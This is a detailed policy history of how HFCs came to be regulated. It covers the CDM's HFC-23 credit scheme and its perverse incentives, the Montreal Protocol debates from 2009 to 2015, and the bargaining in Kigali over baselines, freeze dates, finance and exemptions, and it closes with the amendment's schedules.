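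These profits drew in most of the industry within about a year. By April 2006, the CDM had roughly 700 planned and registered projects, and eleven HFC-23 projects made up 37 per cent of the credits they were expected to earn by 2012. More than half of the projects were for renewable energy, but they made up only 18 per cent of the credits. Wara estimated that rich countries would pay between €250 million and €750 million a year to stop about two-thirds of the developing world's HFC-23 emissions, though stopping all of them would have cost around $31 million. In 2006 a World Bank fund contracted to buy almost 130 million credits from two Chinese factories for €775 million, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), a campaign group.

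The scheme also gave governments a reason not to regulate. Credits were available only for cuts that would not have happened anyway, so a country that ordered its factories to burn HFC-23 would have ended their income from credits. China taxed the credit revenue at 65 per cent instead. Wara calculated that if credits rose above about €15, a factory would still earn more from them after tax than from HCFC-22, and it would again be profitable to make the refrigerant just for the HFC-23 waste.

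### Did factories make more waste to earn more credits?

The CDM's executive board had foreseen the danger. It admitted only factories that had run for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, based their credits on output in that period, and refused to count HFC-23 above 3 per cent of HCFC-22 production. New factories could not earn credits, which removed the incentive to build them to profit from their waste, but also meant that nobody was paying to clean up the waste from new capacity.

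Wara found signs that companies had worked around these limits. The participating factories reported an average by-product rate of 2.99 per cent, just under the maximum, although DuPont had achieved 1.3 per cent at its American plant. Making HFC-23 wastes energy and raw materials, so a manufacturer without credits has good reason to produce as little as possible. The participating factories had also increased HCFC-22 output by about 50 per cent during the reference period, while analysts had predicted 33 per cent. Wara acknowledged that this evidence was circumstantial. A rate of 3 per cent is within the normal range, and demand for air conditioners was growing quickly. His article *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) brought the problem to a wider scientific audience in *Nature*. He told Marketplace, in *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), that the scheme was channelling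 the developed world's money into "this one industry".

Better evidence came from comparing the same factories at different times. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found, using data from the registered projects, that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Critics had already used such figures in 2010, when they formally asked for the CDM's rules to be revised. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked* recounts that many factories had produced exactly the amounts of HCFC-22 and HFC-23 that qualified for credits, and that two had cut their rate of HFC-23 waste when credits were unavailable and raised it again afterwards. Demand for refrigerant alone is unlikely to explain this pattern.

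Similar behaviour appeared in Russia under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for crediting emission cuts in countries that had emission caps. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) studied chemical plants there in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported that the plants' waste gases increased dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013.

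The CDM projects did not necessarily increase emissions overall. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, examined eleven factories in China and one in Mexico between 2006 and 2013. They compared each factory's baseline, the amount of HFC-23 the CDM assumed it would have released without the scheme, with their own estimate of that amount. When the baseline was too high, the factory earned credits for cuts that never happened. When it was too low, for instance because the factory's output had since grown, some real cuts earned no credits. The two errors nearly cancelled out. This result depends on assuming that companies would not have installed equipment to destroy HFC-23 without the credits. That assumption is reasonable for the companies, but harder to defend for their governments, which might have required destruction if leaving it voluntary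 had been less profitable.

Even if the HFC-23 credits were accurate on average, buyers had paid many times the cost of the work. The credits also did harm by rewarding extra production of HCFC-22. A factory that made one extra kilogram of HCFC-22 to obtain the HFC-23 waste earned credits for about 351 kilograms of CO2-equivalent, but the HCFC-22 would cause as much warming as 1,810 kilograms of CO2 once it leaked. The Kyoto Protocol's accounts left out this warming because HCFC-22 was covered by the ozone treaty. The extra supply also lowered the price of HCFC-22 and discouraged makers of refrigerators and air conditioners from switching to safer gases, as the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in *The Curious Case of HFC-23*.

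In November 2010 the European Commissioner for Climate Action proposed to stop European companies from using HFC-23 credits (EUbusiness, 2010), and the EU adopted the ban the following June. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) barred companies in the EU carbon market from using the credits from 1 January 2013. Until 30 April 2013, they could still use credits for earlier cuts to cover their 2012 emissions. The Commission said that most of the projects were in advanced developing countries that could afford such cheap cuts themselves. It also pointed out that EU members were paying through the Multilateral Fund to end HCFC-22 production while their companies were paying through the CDM to keep it going. By July 2015 nineteen projects had received credits for 540 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, about a third of everything the CDM had issued.

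The episode strengthened the case for treating HFCs separately from carbon dioxide. In 2006, Wara had proposed that a future climate regime use separate agreements for different gases, with rich countries paying a small number of emitters the actual cost of stopping. The Multilateral Fund already paid on that basis, and it would have paid a small fraction of what the carbon market did for HFC-23.

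### The faster end of HCFCs, and a forecast

The ozone treaty was meanwhile increasing demand for HFCs by phasing out HCFCs. In September 2007 its parties brought that phase-out forward. Under the old schedule, developing countries could have kept consuming HCFCs at their 2015 level until 2040. They now had to freeze consumption in 2013 at the average for 2009 and 2010, then cut it from that level by 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025, with almost none left after 2030. Developed countries had to cut by 75 per cent in 2010 and 90 per cent in 2015, and complete the phase-out in 2020. Because this change was an adjustment, it did not need ratification.

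Protecting the climate was part of the reason for the change, and the parties agreed to promote substitutes that did as little harm to it as possible, but they did not require them. Two years later, Velders, Fahey and colleagues (2009) estimated in *The large contribution of projected HFC emissions to future climate forcing* that the new schedule would prevent HCFC emissions equivalent to 12 to 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. But they also projected that if developing countries replaced HCFCs as rich ones had, the substitutes would on average have a higher global warming potential than the HCFCs, and the benefit would largely disappear.

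Their forecast began with developing countries' use of HCFCs, which had risen by about 20 per cent a year since 1989. They assumed that demand would grow with national income, at between 3.8 and 6.3 per cent a year after 2012, and subtracted the declining quantity of HCFCs that the treaty allowed. Following the pattern in developed countries, they assumed that HFCs, mostly blends such as R-410A, would fill 77 per cent of the gap, and that other chemicals and technologies would fill the rest. They also assumed that a country's use would stop growing once it reached the level per person that they expected in the United States in 2020, and they allowed for the delay before gas leaks out of equipment.

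On these assumptions, HFC emissions would reach the equivalent of 5.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, about four times as much as earlier scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had suggested. That would equal 9 to 19 per cent of projected carbon dioxide emissions if governments did not limit those either. If governments cut carbon dioxide emissions enough to hold its concentration at 450 parts per million, HFC emissions would equal 28 to 45 per cent of what remained. Developing countries would emit up to nine times as much as developed ones, so Kyoto's caps on developed countries would have missed most of the growth even if they were fully met.

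The forecast assumes no new rules. It depends heavily on developing countries choosing the same gases as rich countries, and Velders and colleagues noted that wider use of other technologies would lower the figures. One of the five scientists, Mack McFarland, worked for DuPont, which stood to gain from limits on HFCs, and another worked for the EPA. Still, the forecast's starting point had independent support. Atmospheric measurements confirmed the rapid growth in HCFCs, and emissions of two HFCs used in blends were already two to three times higher than the older scenarios had assumed for 2007.

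Velders and colleagues also modelled a global cap on HFC consumption followed by cuts of 4 per cent a year, and found that the warming effect of the gases would peak before 2050. McFarland had presented the potential benefits of an agreement to limit HFCs to the ozone treaty's parties in Doha in 2008, before any government had formally proposed one.

### Proposals that went nowhere, 2009 to 2014

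In 2009 two small island states, the Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius, made the first formal proposal to add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Neither country made HFCs or bought many, but both were exposed to rising seas, and the proposal offered a way to slow warming without waiting for an agreement on carbon dioxide.

In 2010 the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted a joint proposal, and Micronesia submitted another. The North American plan was for a phase-down, which would allow limited use to continue, because some uses of HFCs had no good substitute. Developed countries would cut HFCs to 15 per cent of their baseline by 2033, and developing countries would do so by 2043. The plan also covered HFC-23 from factories and would have banned trade in HFCs with non-parties, as the treaty already did for CFCs. The ozone treaty suited the United States, which was a party to it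 but not to the Kyoto Protocol.

The parties discussed these proposals every year without agreeing on them, according to the history in *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. In 2012 they also failed to agree on a narrower decision about HFC-23 emissions from HCFC-22 factories. Opponents would not even let the proposals go to a contact group, a smaller session in which delegates negotiate over a text. At the 2014 meeting in Paris, India, Pakistan and Iran held out against forming one, according to *Montreal Protocol*, a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. The parties agreed only to hold a workshop and an extra meeting in 2015.

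### Could an ozone treaty limit a gas that does not harm ozone?

Opponents argued that a treaty on ozone-depleting substances had no mandate over HFCs, and that any limits on them belonged under the UNFCCC. Some developing countries were still arguing this in November 2015, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 27* (2015). A few asked whether the Protocol allowed the parties to deal with HFCs, and whether doing so would set a precedent for other substances that do not deplete ozone.

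Supporters of the amendment replied by citing the Vienna Convention, the 1985 agreement under which governments negotiated the Protocol. In Article 2, parties agree to cooperate in "harmonizing appropriate policies" to control activities that cause adverse effects by modifying the ozone layer. Article 1 defines adverse effects to include "changes in climate". Countries were adopting HFCs because the Protocol was phasing out CFCs and HCFCs, so supporters argued that managing the side effects of the switch was part of protecting the ozone layer responsibly.

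Read strictly, the Convention's articles don't quite support this. Article 2 of the Convention describes activities that modify the ozone layer, and running an air conditioner on R-410A does not. But supporters only needed to show that the parties were free to act on HFCs, not that the Convention required them to. The Protocol's text was more useful for this. Article 2 of the Protocol lets the parties decide which substances to add to its lists, and it does not say that each one must deplete ozone. Since an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, the legal objection could justify a government's refusal to join, but it was a weak reason for preventing others from going ahead.

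The choice of treaty mattered because it determined who would have to cut. Developing countries relied on the UNFCCC's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which in the Kyoto Protocol had meant caps for rich countries alone. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time and financial help, but they eventually faced binding limits too. Moving HFCs to the Montreal Protocol would therefore put binding limits on India and China, which they had so far avoided for any greenhouse gas under the climate treaty. A careless amendment could also have weakened rich countries' commitments. The UNFCCC covers only gases that the Montreal Protocol does not control, so HFCs might have been removed from the climate treaty and from the totals that developed countries had promised to cut. The North American proposal dealt with this by leaving duties under the climate treaty unchanged.

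Past experience also made some governments suspicious. In 2015, delegates from developing countries complained that they had felt pressed into adopting HFCs to speed up the end of HCFCs. They said other parties had then told them to abandon HFCs just after their companies had paid for the new equipment. Others said the Multilateral Fund had paid too little, attached too many conditions, or restricted which technologies they could choose.

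### What changed between 2013 and 2015

The first large shift came from China, which made more HCFC-22 than any other country and had a fast-growing HFC industry. In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at the Sunnylands estate in California and agreed to work with other countries to phase down HFCs using "the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol". The Montreal Protocol would control the supply of HFCs, while the climate treaty would continue to cover accounting for and reporting emissions. Their understanding set no dates or quantities and bound neither country, but it made it much harder to describe the proposal as an attempt by rich countries to shift their burden onto poor ones.

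The EU then passed its own law, a 2014 regulation on fluorinated gases that set quotas, measured in CO2-equivalent, for companies that put HFCs on the European market. The total was to fall in steps to 21 per cent of the 2009–2012 average by 2030. From 2017 importers of air conditioners and refrigerators would also need quota for the HFCs inside, which the Montreal Protocol's definition of consumption does not count against the importing country. The law gave manufacturers outside Europe that wanted to keep selling there a reason to develop products without high-warming HFCs. It also made an international agreement cheaper for the EU, since European companies would have to make deep cuts in any case, and it gave European governments a reason to want similar limits on competitors elsewhere.

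India moved later and less completely. In September 2014 Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Obama issued a statement endorsing the use of the ozone treaty's institutions for HFCs, but two months later India's delegation helped block talks in Paris. In April 2015 India proposed its own amendment. *African group spurs progress* (2015), an account of that month's meeting in Bangkok, credited the Indian proposal and pressure from African countries with energizing the talks, though Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states remained opposed.

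India proposed that developing countries should have fifteen years longer than developed ones before their cuts began, and that rich countries should pay to convert factories. The proposal divided nineteen HFCs into four groups according to their warming potential and the availability of affordable substitutes. Indian companies could have kept expanding their use of HFCs until about 2030, and with a late baseline, that expansion would have raised the level from which their cuts were measured. Down To Earth's *MOP concludes with a hope to bring an amendment* reported that the Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in Delhi, called the plan the "least ambitious, yet the most equitable" of the four then before the parties. The others came from North America, the EU, and a group of eight island states that included Micronesia and the Philippines.

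TEAP, the treaty's technical panel, later estimated what each plan would save by 2050 and how much the Multilateral Fund would have to pay to convert factories. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported the figures in October 2016.

| Proposal | Savings in developed countries (billion tonnes CO2-equivalent) | Savings in developing countries (billion tonnes CO2-equivalent) | Cost to the Fund (US$ billion) |
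|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 10.7 | 75.9 | 3.4–5.3 |
| Island states | 12.5 | 74.9 | 4.6–7.0 |
| EU | 11.5 | 53.3 | 5.6–8.5 |
| India | 10.0 | 26.1 | 9.3–14.2 |

The plans were almost equally demanding for developed countries and differed mainly in how soon developing countries would have to start. India's plan would have cut HFCs in developing countries by about a third as much as North America's. It would also have cost the Fund nearly three times as much, presumably because many more factories would have installed HFC equipment before the cuts began. TEAP's figures leave out HFC-23 and costs such as training. They also cover only what donors would pay, so they are not enough to tell whether the faster plans would have been cheaper for the developing countries themselves.

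### The producers' interest in a new gas

The companies that sold HFCs in rich countries did not oppose limits on them as they had opposed limits on CFCs in the early years of that dispute. By 2009 they had a substitute to sell. A 2006 European law required carmakers to stop using refrigerants with a global warming potential above 150 in new cars, in stages between 2011 and 2017. This ruled out HFC-134a. The American companies DuPont and Honeywell jointly developed HFO-1234yf to replace it and held patents on its use. In December 2014 Honeywell announced that it and its suppliers would invest about $300 million to expand production in the United States.

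The older HFCs had become a less attractive business because their main patents had expired and Chinese factories could make them cheaply. An HFO sold for several times as much, but few customers would pay the difference while HFC-134a remained freely available. A worldwide limit on HFCs would create a market for HFOs, as the limits on CFCs had done for HFCs. DuPont, a leading producer, promoted such a limit in a presentation in Doha before the island states made their proposal, but this does not show that producers caused the governments to act. The companies had invested in HFO-1234yf in response to European law, and the island states had reasons of their own.

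Patents also made agreement harder. Developing countries feared that they would have to give up a cheap gas and buy an expensive one from a few foreign companies. Delegates at the 2015 talks listed licensing fees and intellectual property among the unresolved problems. Some equipment could use unpatented gases instead of HFOs, such as hydrocarbons in household refrigerators and ammonia in large industrial plants. There were fewer alternatives for larger air conditioners, and in countries without safety standards for flammable gases. The developing countries therefore wanted any agreement to leave the choice of technology to them.

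### Dubai, November 2015

The parties met in Dubai from 1 to 5 November 2015, having just agreed to form a contact group on HFCs. They had argued for six years over whether they could discuss the subject, and one participant told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, "At least now it's no longer taboo." An Australian and a Chinese delegate led the group. Developing countries insisted on discussing their difficulties before the text of an amendment, and some of the amendment's supporters suspected them of trying to use up the time. But after two days of complaints about the HCFC phase-out, the developed countries offered concessions.

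Most of these concerned money. The Multilateral Fund would remain the channel for finance, and developed countries would contribute more money if developing countries accepted obligations on HFCs. The Fund would also help companies that had already converted once. A manufacturer that had switched from HCFC-22 to R-410A, for example, could claim the agreed incremental costs of switching again. Developing countries could choose which industries to convert first and which technologies to use. Delegates also accepted that countries with very hot climates would need an exemption, because it was uncertain how well some substitutes would work there.

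India remained cautious even though it had submitted its own proposal. It reminded the meeting that the UNFCCC controlled greenhouse gases, and it opposed a draft request for TEAP to update its scenarios for reducing HFCs. The last holdout, a developing country that the Bulletin did not name, resisted the draft decision through about fifteen hours of informal talks and won a series of further concessions. The rules allowed the parties to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote, but they had a strong tradition of consensus, and an outvoted country could still have refused to ratify.

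Some also worried about the treaty's future. One observer in Dubai remarked that without an amendment, the parties would meet less and less often until they had phased out HCFCs and had no work left. The officials, experts and Fund staff who had built careers around the Protocol therefore had an interest in giving it a new task, though many also believed the Protocol was the best instrument available.

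The meeting closed at 2:41 in the morning on 6 November. The parties had decided to "work within the Montreal Protocol" towards an HFC amendment in 2016, and to hold extra meetings to negotiate it. This largely settled which treaty would limit HFCs. They had also endorsed the concessions on finance, flexibility and hot climates, but these would take effect only as part of a complete agreement. They still had to negotiate the dates, the baselines, the costs the Fund would cover and the terms for obtaining patented technology. Those negotiations would end in Kigali eleven months later.

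## The bargain struck in Kigali, October 2016

### Why a later start would have cost more

When delegates met in Kigali in October 2016, they were still considering proposals from North America, the island states, the EU and India. TEAP's estimates gave them a reason to prefer an early start. For each tonne of CO2-equivalent saved in developing countries by 2050, the Multilateral Fund would have paid 5 to 7 cents under the North American plan and 36 to 54 cents under India's.

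Most of the difference came from the date of the freeze, the year developing countries would first have to hold their HFCs at the baseline. North America proposed 2021 and India 2031. TEAP assumed that the Fund would pay to convert the manufacturing capacity in place in the freeze year, according to the summary in UNEP's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Twenty-Eighth ...* (2016). TEAP priced the work per kilogram of HFC a factory used, at $11 to $15 for stationary air conditioners and $4 to $6 for car air conditioners. Converting a factory that used 100 tonnes a year to make stationary air conditioners would therefore cost $1.1 to $1.5 million. If the industry doubled during the ten extra years, the Fund would have to pay for twice as much conversion, including factories that companies had built knowing limits were coming.

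A late start would also have raised the baseline. TEAP put the developing countries' combined baseline at 836 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year under the North American plan and 2,417 million under India's. After a cut to 15 per cent of baseline, these countries could have consumed 125 million tonnes a year in the first case and 363 million in the second.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to India. India had left the steps between the freeze and the final cut for later negotiation, so TEAP assumed none before 2050. It treated the EU's plan the same way, and the EU protested. The Delhi researchers who had called India's plan the most equitable of the four reworked TEAP's data in the Centre for Science and Environment's *Is quibbling over the 2020-22/ 2024-26 baseline for A5 parties worthwhile* (2016). They estimated that a 2029 freeze followed by regular cuts would save about 51 billion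 tonnes, nearly twice TEAP's figure for the Indian plan. A fairly late start would still have lost some of the benefit, but much less than TEAP's figures implied.

Delegates also disagreed about which costs to count. Saudi Arabia, supported by Argentina, Egypt, Kuwait and others, wanted TEAP to estimate the full cost of conversion, not only the Fund's share. TEAP's experts acknowledged that they had left out the disposal of old equipment. They also had not considered whether countries might make extra HFCs during the baseline years to raise their own limits, according to UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016). The experience with HFC-23 credits made that a reasonable worry.

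### From six groups of developing countries to two

At talks in Vienna in July 2016, developing countries had split into six groups, each with its own baseline years and freeze date. The table below compares their offers, as listed by UNEP, with the dates they accepted three months later.

| Countries | Baseline years offered in July | Freeze offered in July | Freeze agreed in Kigali |
|---|---|---|---|
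| African Group, Pacific islands, much of Latin America | 2017–2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Argentina, Cuba, English-speaking Caribbean | 2021–2023 | 2025 | 2024 |
| China | 2019–2025 | 2025–2026 | 2024 |
| Pakistan | 2019–2025 | 2025–2026 | 2028 |
| Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Iran | 2024–2027 | 2029 | 2028 |
| India | 2028–2030 | 2031 | 2028 |

By 8 October the developing countries had narrowed the six options to two. Kuwait, speaking for all the developing countries, proposed one baseline averaging consumption in 2020–2022 and another averaging consumption in 2024–2026. They attached two conditions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8–10 October 2016* (2016). Developed countries would have to cut their HFCs by 70 per cent by 2027, three years earlier than they had offered, and give up the HCFC component of their own baseline.

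The HCFC component is an allowance for countries that had not finished replacing HCFCs during the baseline years. Their HFC use was still low, so a baseline based on HFCs alone would leave them little room to complete the switch. The parties therefore add a share of each country's old HCFC baseline. A larger share makes every later limit easier to meet.

Developed countries were reluctant to respond until they knew more. Canada complained that it could not judge the climate benefit without knowing which countries would choose which baseline. China replied that developing countries' positions were very diverse and that each country should be able to choose, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 October 2016* (2016). Saudi Arabia objected to sorting countries by fixed criteria such as income or consumption. The parties eventually avoided criteria by naming the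 members of the later group: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf states. Every other developing country, including China, went into the earlier group. The Protocol had never before subdivided its two classes of country.

Two baselines appealed to India mainly because they separated it from China. Down To Earth reported that China's HFC consumption, measured in CO2-equivalent, was about 20 times India's. Per person, Indians used 17 grams of HFCs a year, the Chinese 117 and people in developed countries about 470. The magazine argued that a treaty that gave poorer countries more time because they used less should also distinguish between China and India. It added that developed countries could meet their proposed schedule without changing much, since their use was already due to fall. India offered to move its baseline from 2028–2030 to 2024–2026, but in return it wanted a faster cut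 by developed countries, more money, and technology.

The Centre for Science and Environment estimated how much this concession to India would reduce the climate benefit. If all developing countries took the earlier baseline, they would save about 64 billion tonnes by 2050. If only China did so and the rest took the later one, they would save about 59 billion, or 8 per cent less. The Centre concluded that rich countries were risking the whole agreement over a "non-issue". The 59 billion figure is a weighted average (0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 51 = 58.8), so it depends on China's share of developing countries' consumption staying at 60 per cent until 2050. If India's market grew faster than China's, as seems likely given its low starting point, the loss would be larger. But more than a hundred other developing countries joined the earlier group, which made the loss smaller.

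The developed countries partly met the two conditions. Most of them kept an HCFC component of 15 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for developing countries, and they agreed to reach the 70 per cent cut in 2029.

### A disputed year in Southeast Asia

The choice of baseline years largely determined the freeze date. China wanted at least two years between the last baseline year and the freeze, Saudi Arabia agreed, and the EU was willing to consider it. So a baseline ending in 2022 led to a freeze in 2024, and one ending in 2026 led to a freeze in 2028.

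Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia wanted the freeze to start in 2025 instead of 2024. An extra year matters in a growing market, because a country whose consumption has risen above its baseline must bring it back down by the freeze date. Indonesia said it had consulted its industry and had a mandate for 2025 only. Thailand feared its companies would not be ready in 2024. None of the three blocked the agreement, but Indonesia asked the meeting to record its position, and the chair confirmed that the meeting's report would include all three countries' statements. The EU thanked Indonesia and Thailand for their flexibility and pointed out that the large HCFC component in the baseline would make the limit easier to meet.

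African, Latin American and island states had given up more. Many had wanted to freeze HFCs in 2021, and they accepted 2024 so that developing countries would be split into only two groups, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016). After countries adopted the amendment, Micronesia invited them to sign a declaration in favour of acting as early as 2021.

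### Relief for very hot countries

Kuwait told the meeting that cooling was a necessity in its region, not a luxury. Air conditioners work harder as the outdoor air gets hotter, and Gulf governments doubted that the substitutes would perform well enough in the heat. On 22 September the US Department of Energy had published tests of rooftop units in which several substitutes for HCFC-22 and R-410A performed as well as those gases in extreme heat. Experts from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and India had helped guide the tests. But TEAP told delegates that manufacturers would have to redesign some equipment for hot climates and that it could not say how much this would add to prices.

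The parties had already settled the main terms of an exemption before Kigali. It covers countries where the average monthly peak temperature exceeds 35°C for at least two months a year, measured over ten years, and it applies only to certain kinds of air conditioner for which no suitable substitute exists. It begins with a country's freeze and lasts four years, after which the parties can renew it. The Fund will not pay to replace gas for which a country is claiming the exemption. The temperature test suits the Gulf better than the humid tropics. One delegate cited the heat and crowding in tropical cities and asked for a technology review before any freeze, but the parties did not make the earlier group's freeze conditional on one.

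### India's order on HFC-23

On 13 October, the day ministers joined the talks, India ordered its five HCFC-22 factories to burn their HFC-23. The Centre for Science and Environment's *At Kigali climate meet, India announces domestic law to eliminate emissions* (2016) estimated that this would prevent emissions of about 100 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent over fifteen years. All five companies had earned Clean Development Mechanism credits for destroying the gas, but lost the incentive to continue when the credits stopped.

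The order cost India little. A hundred million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over fifteen years is about 450 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. At the cost Wara reported a decade earlier, burning that much would cost roughly €1.3 million a year, and the companies already had the incinerators. The announcement was more useful as a bargaining move. China and some other developing countries wanted the Fund to pay for destroying HFC-23. Business Standard reported that India's government said its order would make such requests hard to defend. Chandra Bhushan of the Centre agreed, calling it unfair for companies that had made so much money from the gas to ask for more.

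China nevertheless got most of what it wanted. With American support, it proposed that controls on HFC-23 begin in 2020, and the final decision listed the cost of reducing these emissions among the expenses the Fund should cover. India had shown that it would act without being paid, but had not persuaded the parties to expect the same of others.

### Russia's terms, and its objection to paying

Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan count as developed countries under the Protocol, so they faced the earliest cuts and would have to help pay for developing countries' cuts. Russia argued that it would need three years to bring an amendment into force and write regulations. It also argued that neither it nor Belarus could freeze consumption before 2021. The five made a larger HCFC component a condition of any agreement, and they received 25 per cent instead of 15. Their first cut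 was also smaller and set a year later, but they must match other developed countries' cuts by 2029.

Russia raised a second objection in the final session, with little time left to discuss it. The session opened at one o'clock on Saturday morning, and delegates were reading through the whole text for the first time. Russia complained that nobody had properly examined how much money the work on HFCs would require. It proposed adding a sentence to Article 10, which governs the Fund, to make contributions for that work voluntary. The EU answered that this would undermine a very important part of the agreement. It said that developed countries were willing to provide additional money, and that many parties had accepted an amendment only on that condition.

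The five countries then agreed to drop the sentence if Russia could explain their position before the meeting took up the amendment and have its statement recorded. Russia said that HFCs do not damage the ozone layer and so fall outside the Protocol's mandate. It argued that governments had created the Fund in 1990 to protect ozone, so regulating HFCs would depend on voluntary contributions alone. Belarus supported the statement.

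The two sides did not resolve the disagreement. The parties decided that the Fund would finance the HFC cuts and that developed countries would provide "sufficient additional financial resources", with no exception for Russia. A statement in a meeting report does not change a treaty, so the text favours the EU's reading. But Russia now had a written basis for refusing to pay later, and the other parties got their amendment, which was adopted by consensus at 6:54 a.m. on 15 October.

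### What moved the holdouts

Money was the most public inducement. Three weeks before the meeting, sixteen governments, including the United States, Japan and Germany, announced $27 million for the Multilateral Fund in 2017, on condition that the parties adopted an ambitious amendment with a sufficiently early freeze. Nineteen philanthropists and foundations, among them Bill Gates and the Hewlett Foundation, offered another $53 million for energy-efficient cooling, according to the White House's *Leaders from 100+ Countries Call for Ambitious Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2016). Only the earlier group of developing countries could use the philanthropists' money, as IGSD's *Nearly 200 Countries Adopt Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol* (2016) explains. (IGSD is an American advocacy group that supported the amendment.)

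The Centre for Science and Environment accused developed countries of using the "lure of early finance" and the exemption for hot climates to isolate countries that wanted the later baseline. If that was the aim, it failed with the main holdouts, since India, Pakistan, Iran and the Gulf states all chose the later baseline. The two pledges together came to about 2 per cent of TEAP's lowest estimate of what the Fund would need, which was hardly enough to sway a large country.

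The Fund's long-term promise probably mattered more. The parties had agreed on most of its financial rules in July, and the final list of eligible costs was broad. It included profits lost when a factory closed, patent fees, training to handle flammable gases, and research to adapt low-warming substitutes. Covering research partly met India's old complaint that the Fund would pay it to buy technology but not to develop its own. This commitment was necessary for an agreement, but both groups of developing countries could use it, so it does not explain the dates they chose.

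Bargaining over time explains those dates better. The Gulf states got the freeze year and baseline they had asked for in July. Pakistan got a later freeze than it had offered. India accepted a freeze three years earlier than it had sought, but it can postpone the freeze by two years, to 2030, after a technology review if its cooling industries grow faster than an agreed threshold, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves the negotiating position adopted by the Government*, a statement on the prime minister's website. The government presented the result as a success that left room for domestic manufacturers to grow. It also said that the cabinet had approved baseline options ranging from 2024 to 2030, which would mean that the negotiators settled for the earliest dates allowed. But the cabinet gave its approval after the meeting, so the range is poor evidence of what India had originally been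 prepared to accept.

Diplomatic pressure may account for some of India's movement, and it almost certainly helped the parties finish that week. More than 100 governments, including all 54 in Africa, had called for an early freeze, so the holdouts could no longer claim to speak for the developing world. The US Secretary of State, John Kerry, had visited New Delhi before the meeting, and he also came to Kigali. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 13 October 2016* (2016), the main negotiating group broke up on Thursday evening after 90 minutes of what delegates called "circular arguments" and "stalling", and one insider said there would be no amendment in Kigali. The next day, high-level meetings between pairs of countries and a small informal group produced the final package. With more than 40 ministers present, negotiators could not delay by saying they had to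 consult their capitals.

American campaigners put more weight on industry's readiness. NRDC's *India can help prevent temperature rise globally* (2016) argued that India would gain from moving early because the Indian manufacturer Godrej was already selling air conditioners with low-warming gases, and Honeywell had licensed an Indian company to make HFO-1234yf. More than 500 companies and organisations, including chemical producers and equipment makers, also endorsed an ambitious amendment. But many firms in developing countries were much less prepared. Delegates said small foam manufacturers could not safely use flammable substitutes, and TEAP's experts agreed that HFOs were still too expensive for them.

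The long schedule reduced this problem because governments did not need every substitute to be available in 2016. When one delegate worried about untested technology, the EU's climate commissioner, Miguel Arias Cañete, replied that the proposed schedules ran to 2045 or 2047 and that technology would change in the meantime. It is harder to explain why China, the largest producer, accepted a freeze one or two years earlier than it had offered. Down To Earth noted that China exported much of its output, mostly to developed countries, which were about to cut their own use. Its factories would therefore have lost some of their market whatever date China chose, which may have made an earlier freeze easier to accept.

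Delegates discussed the trade ban only on the last night, when China asked for confirmation that it would not apply until several years after the other controls, and India and the United States agreed. The treaty had contained a trade ban since 1987, so governments may have taken one for granted, but the daily reports do not record any holdout giving way because of it.

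## What the amendment requires

In the final session at Kigali, the parties adopted two documents. The first is the amendment, printed in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). It consists almost entirely of words to insert into the Montreal Protocol. The second, UNEP's *Decision XXVIII/2*, supplies details that the amendment leaves open, including the countries on the later schedules and the terms of the exemption for hot countries. Countries don't ratify decisions, so the parties can revise these details at a later meeting without going back to national parliaments.

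The amendment adds eighteen HFCs to the Protocol's lists of controlled substances. Seventeen are gases that companies make to sell, and the eighteenth, HFC-23, is in a separate group because an extra rule applies to it. HFOs are not on the lists. In the final session, China had HFC-161 removed because its global warming potential is only 12. Switzerland and Norway worried that companies might turn to unlisted HFCs with a significant warming effect, and proposed that governments discourage such gases and report any they found. The meeting postponed the proposal until 2017.

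### Baselines and schedules

Each year's limit is a percentage of a party's baseline. The baseline is the party's average HFC consumption over three set years plus a share of its HCFC baseline, the reference level for the earlier phase-out of HCFCs. A party that makes HFCs also has a baseline for production, and must keep both its consumption and its production within their limits.

| | Most developed countries | Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Most developing countries, including China | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf states |
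|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years averaged for HFCs | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit (% of baseline) | 90% from 2019 | 95% from 2020 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| Second limit | 60% from 2024 | 65% from 2025 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
| Third limit | 30% from 2029 | 30% from 2029 | 70% from 2035 | 80% from 2037 |
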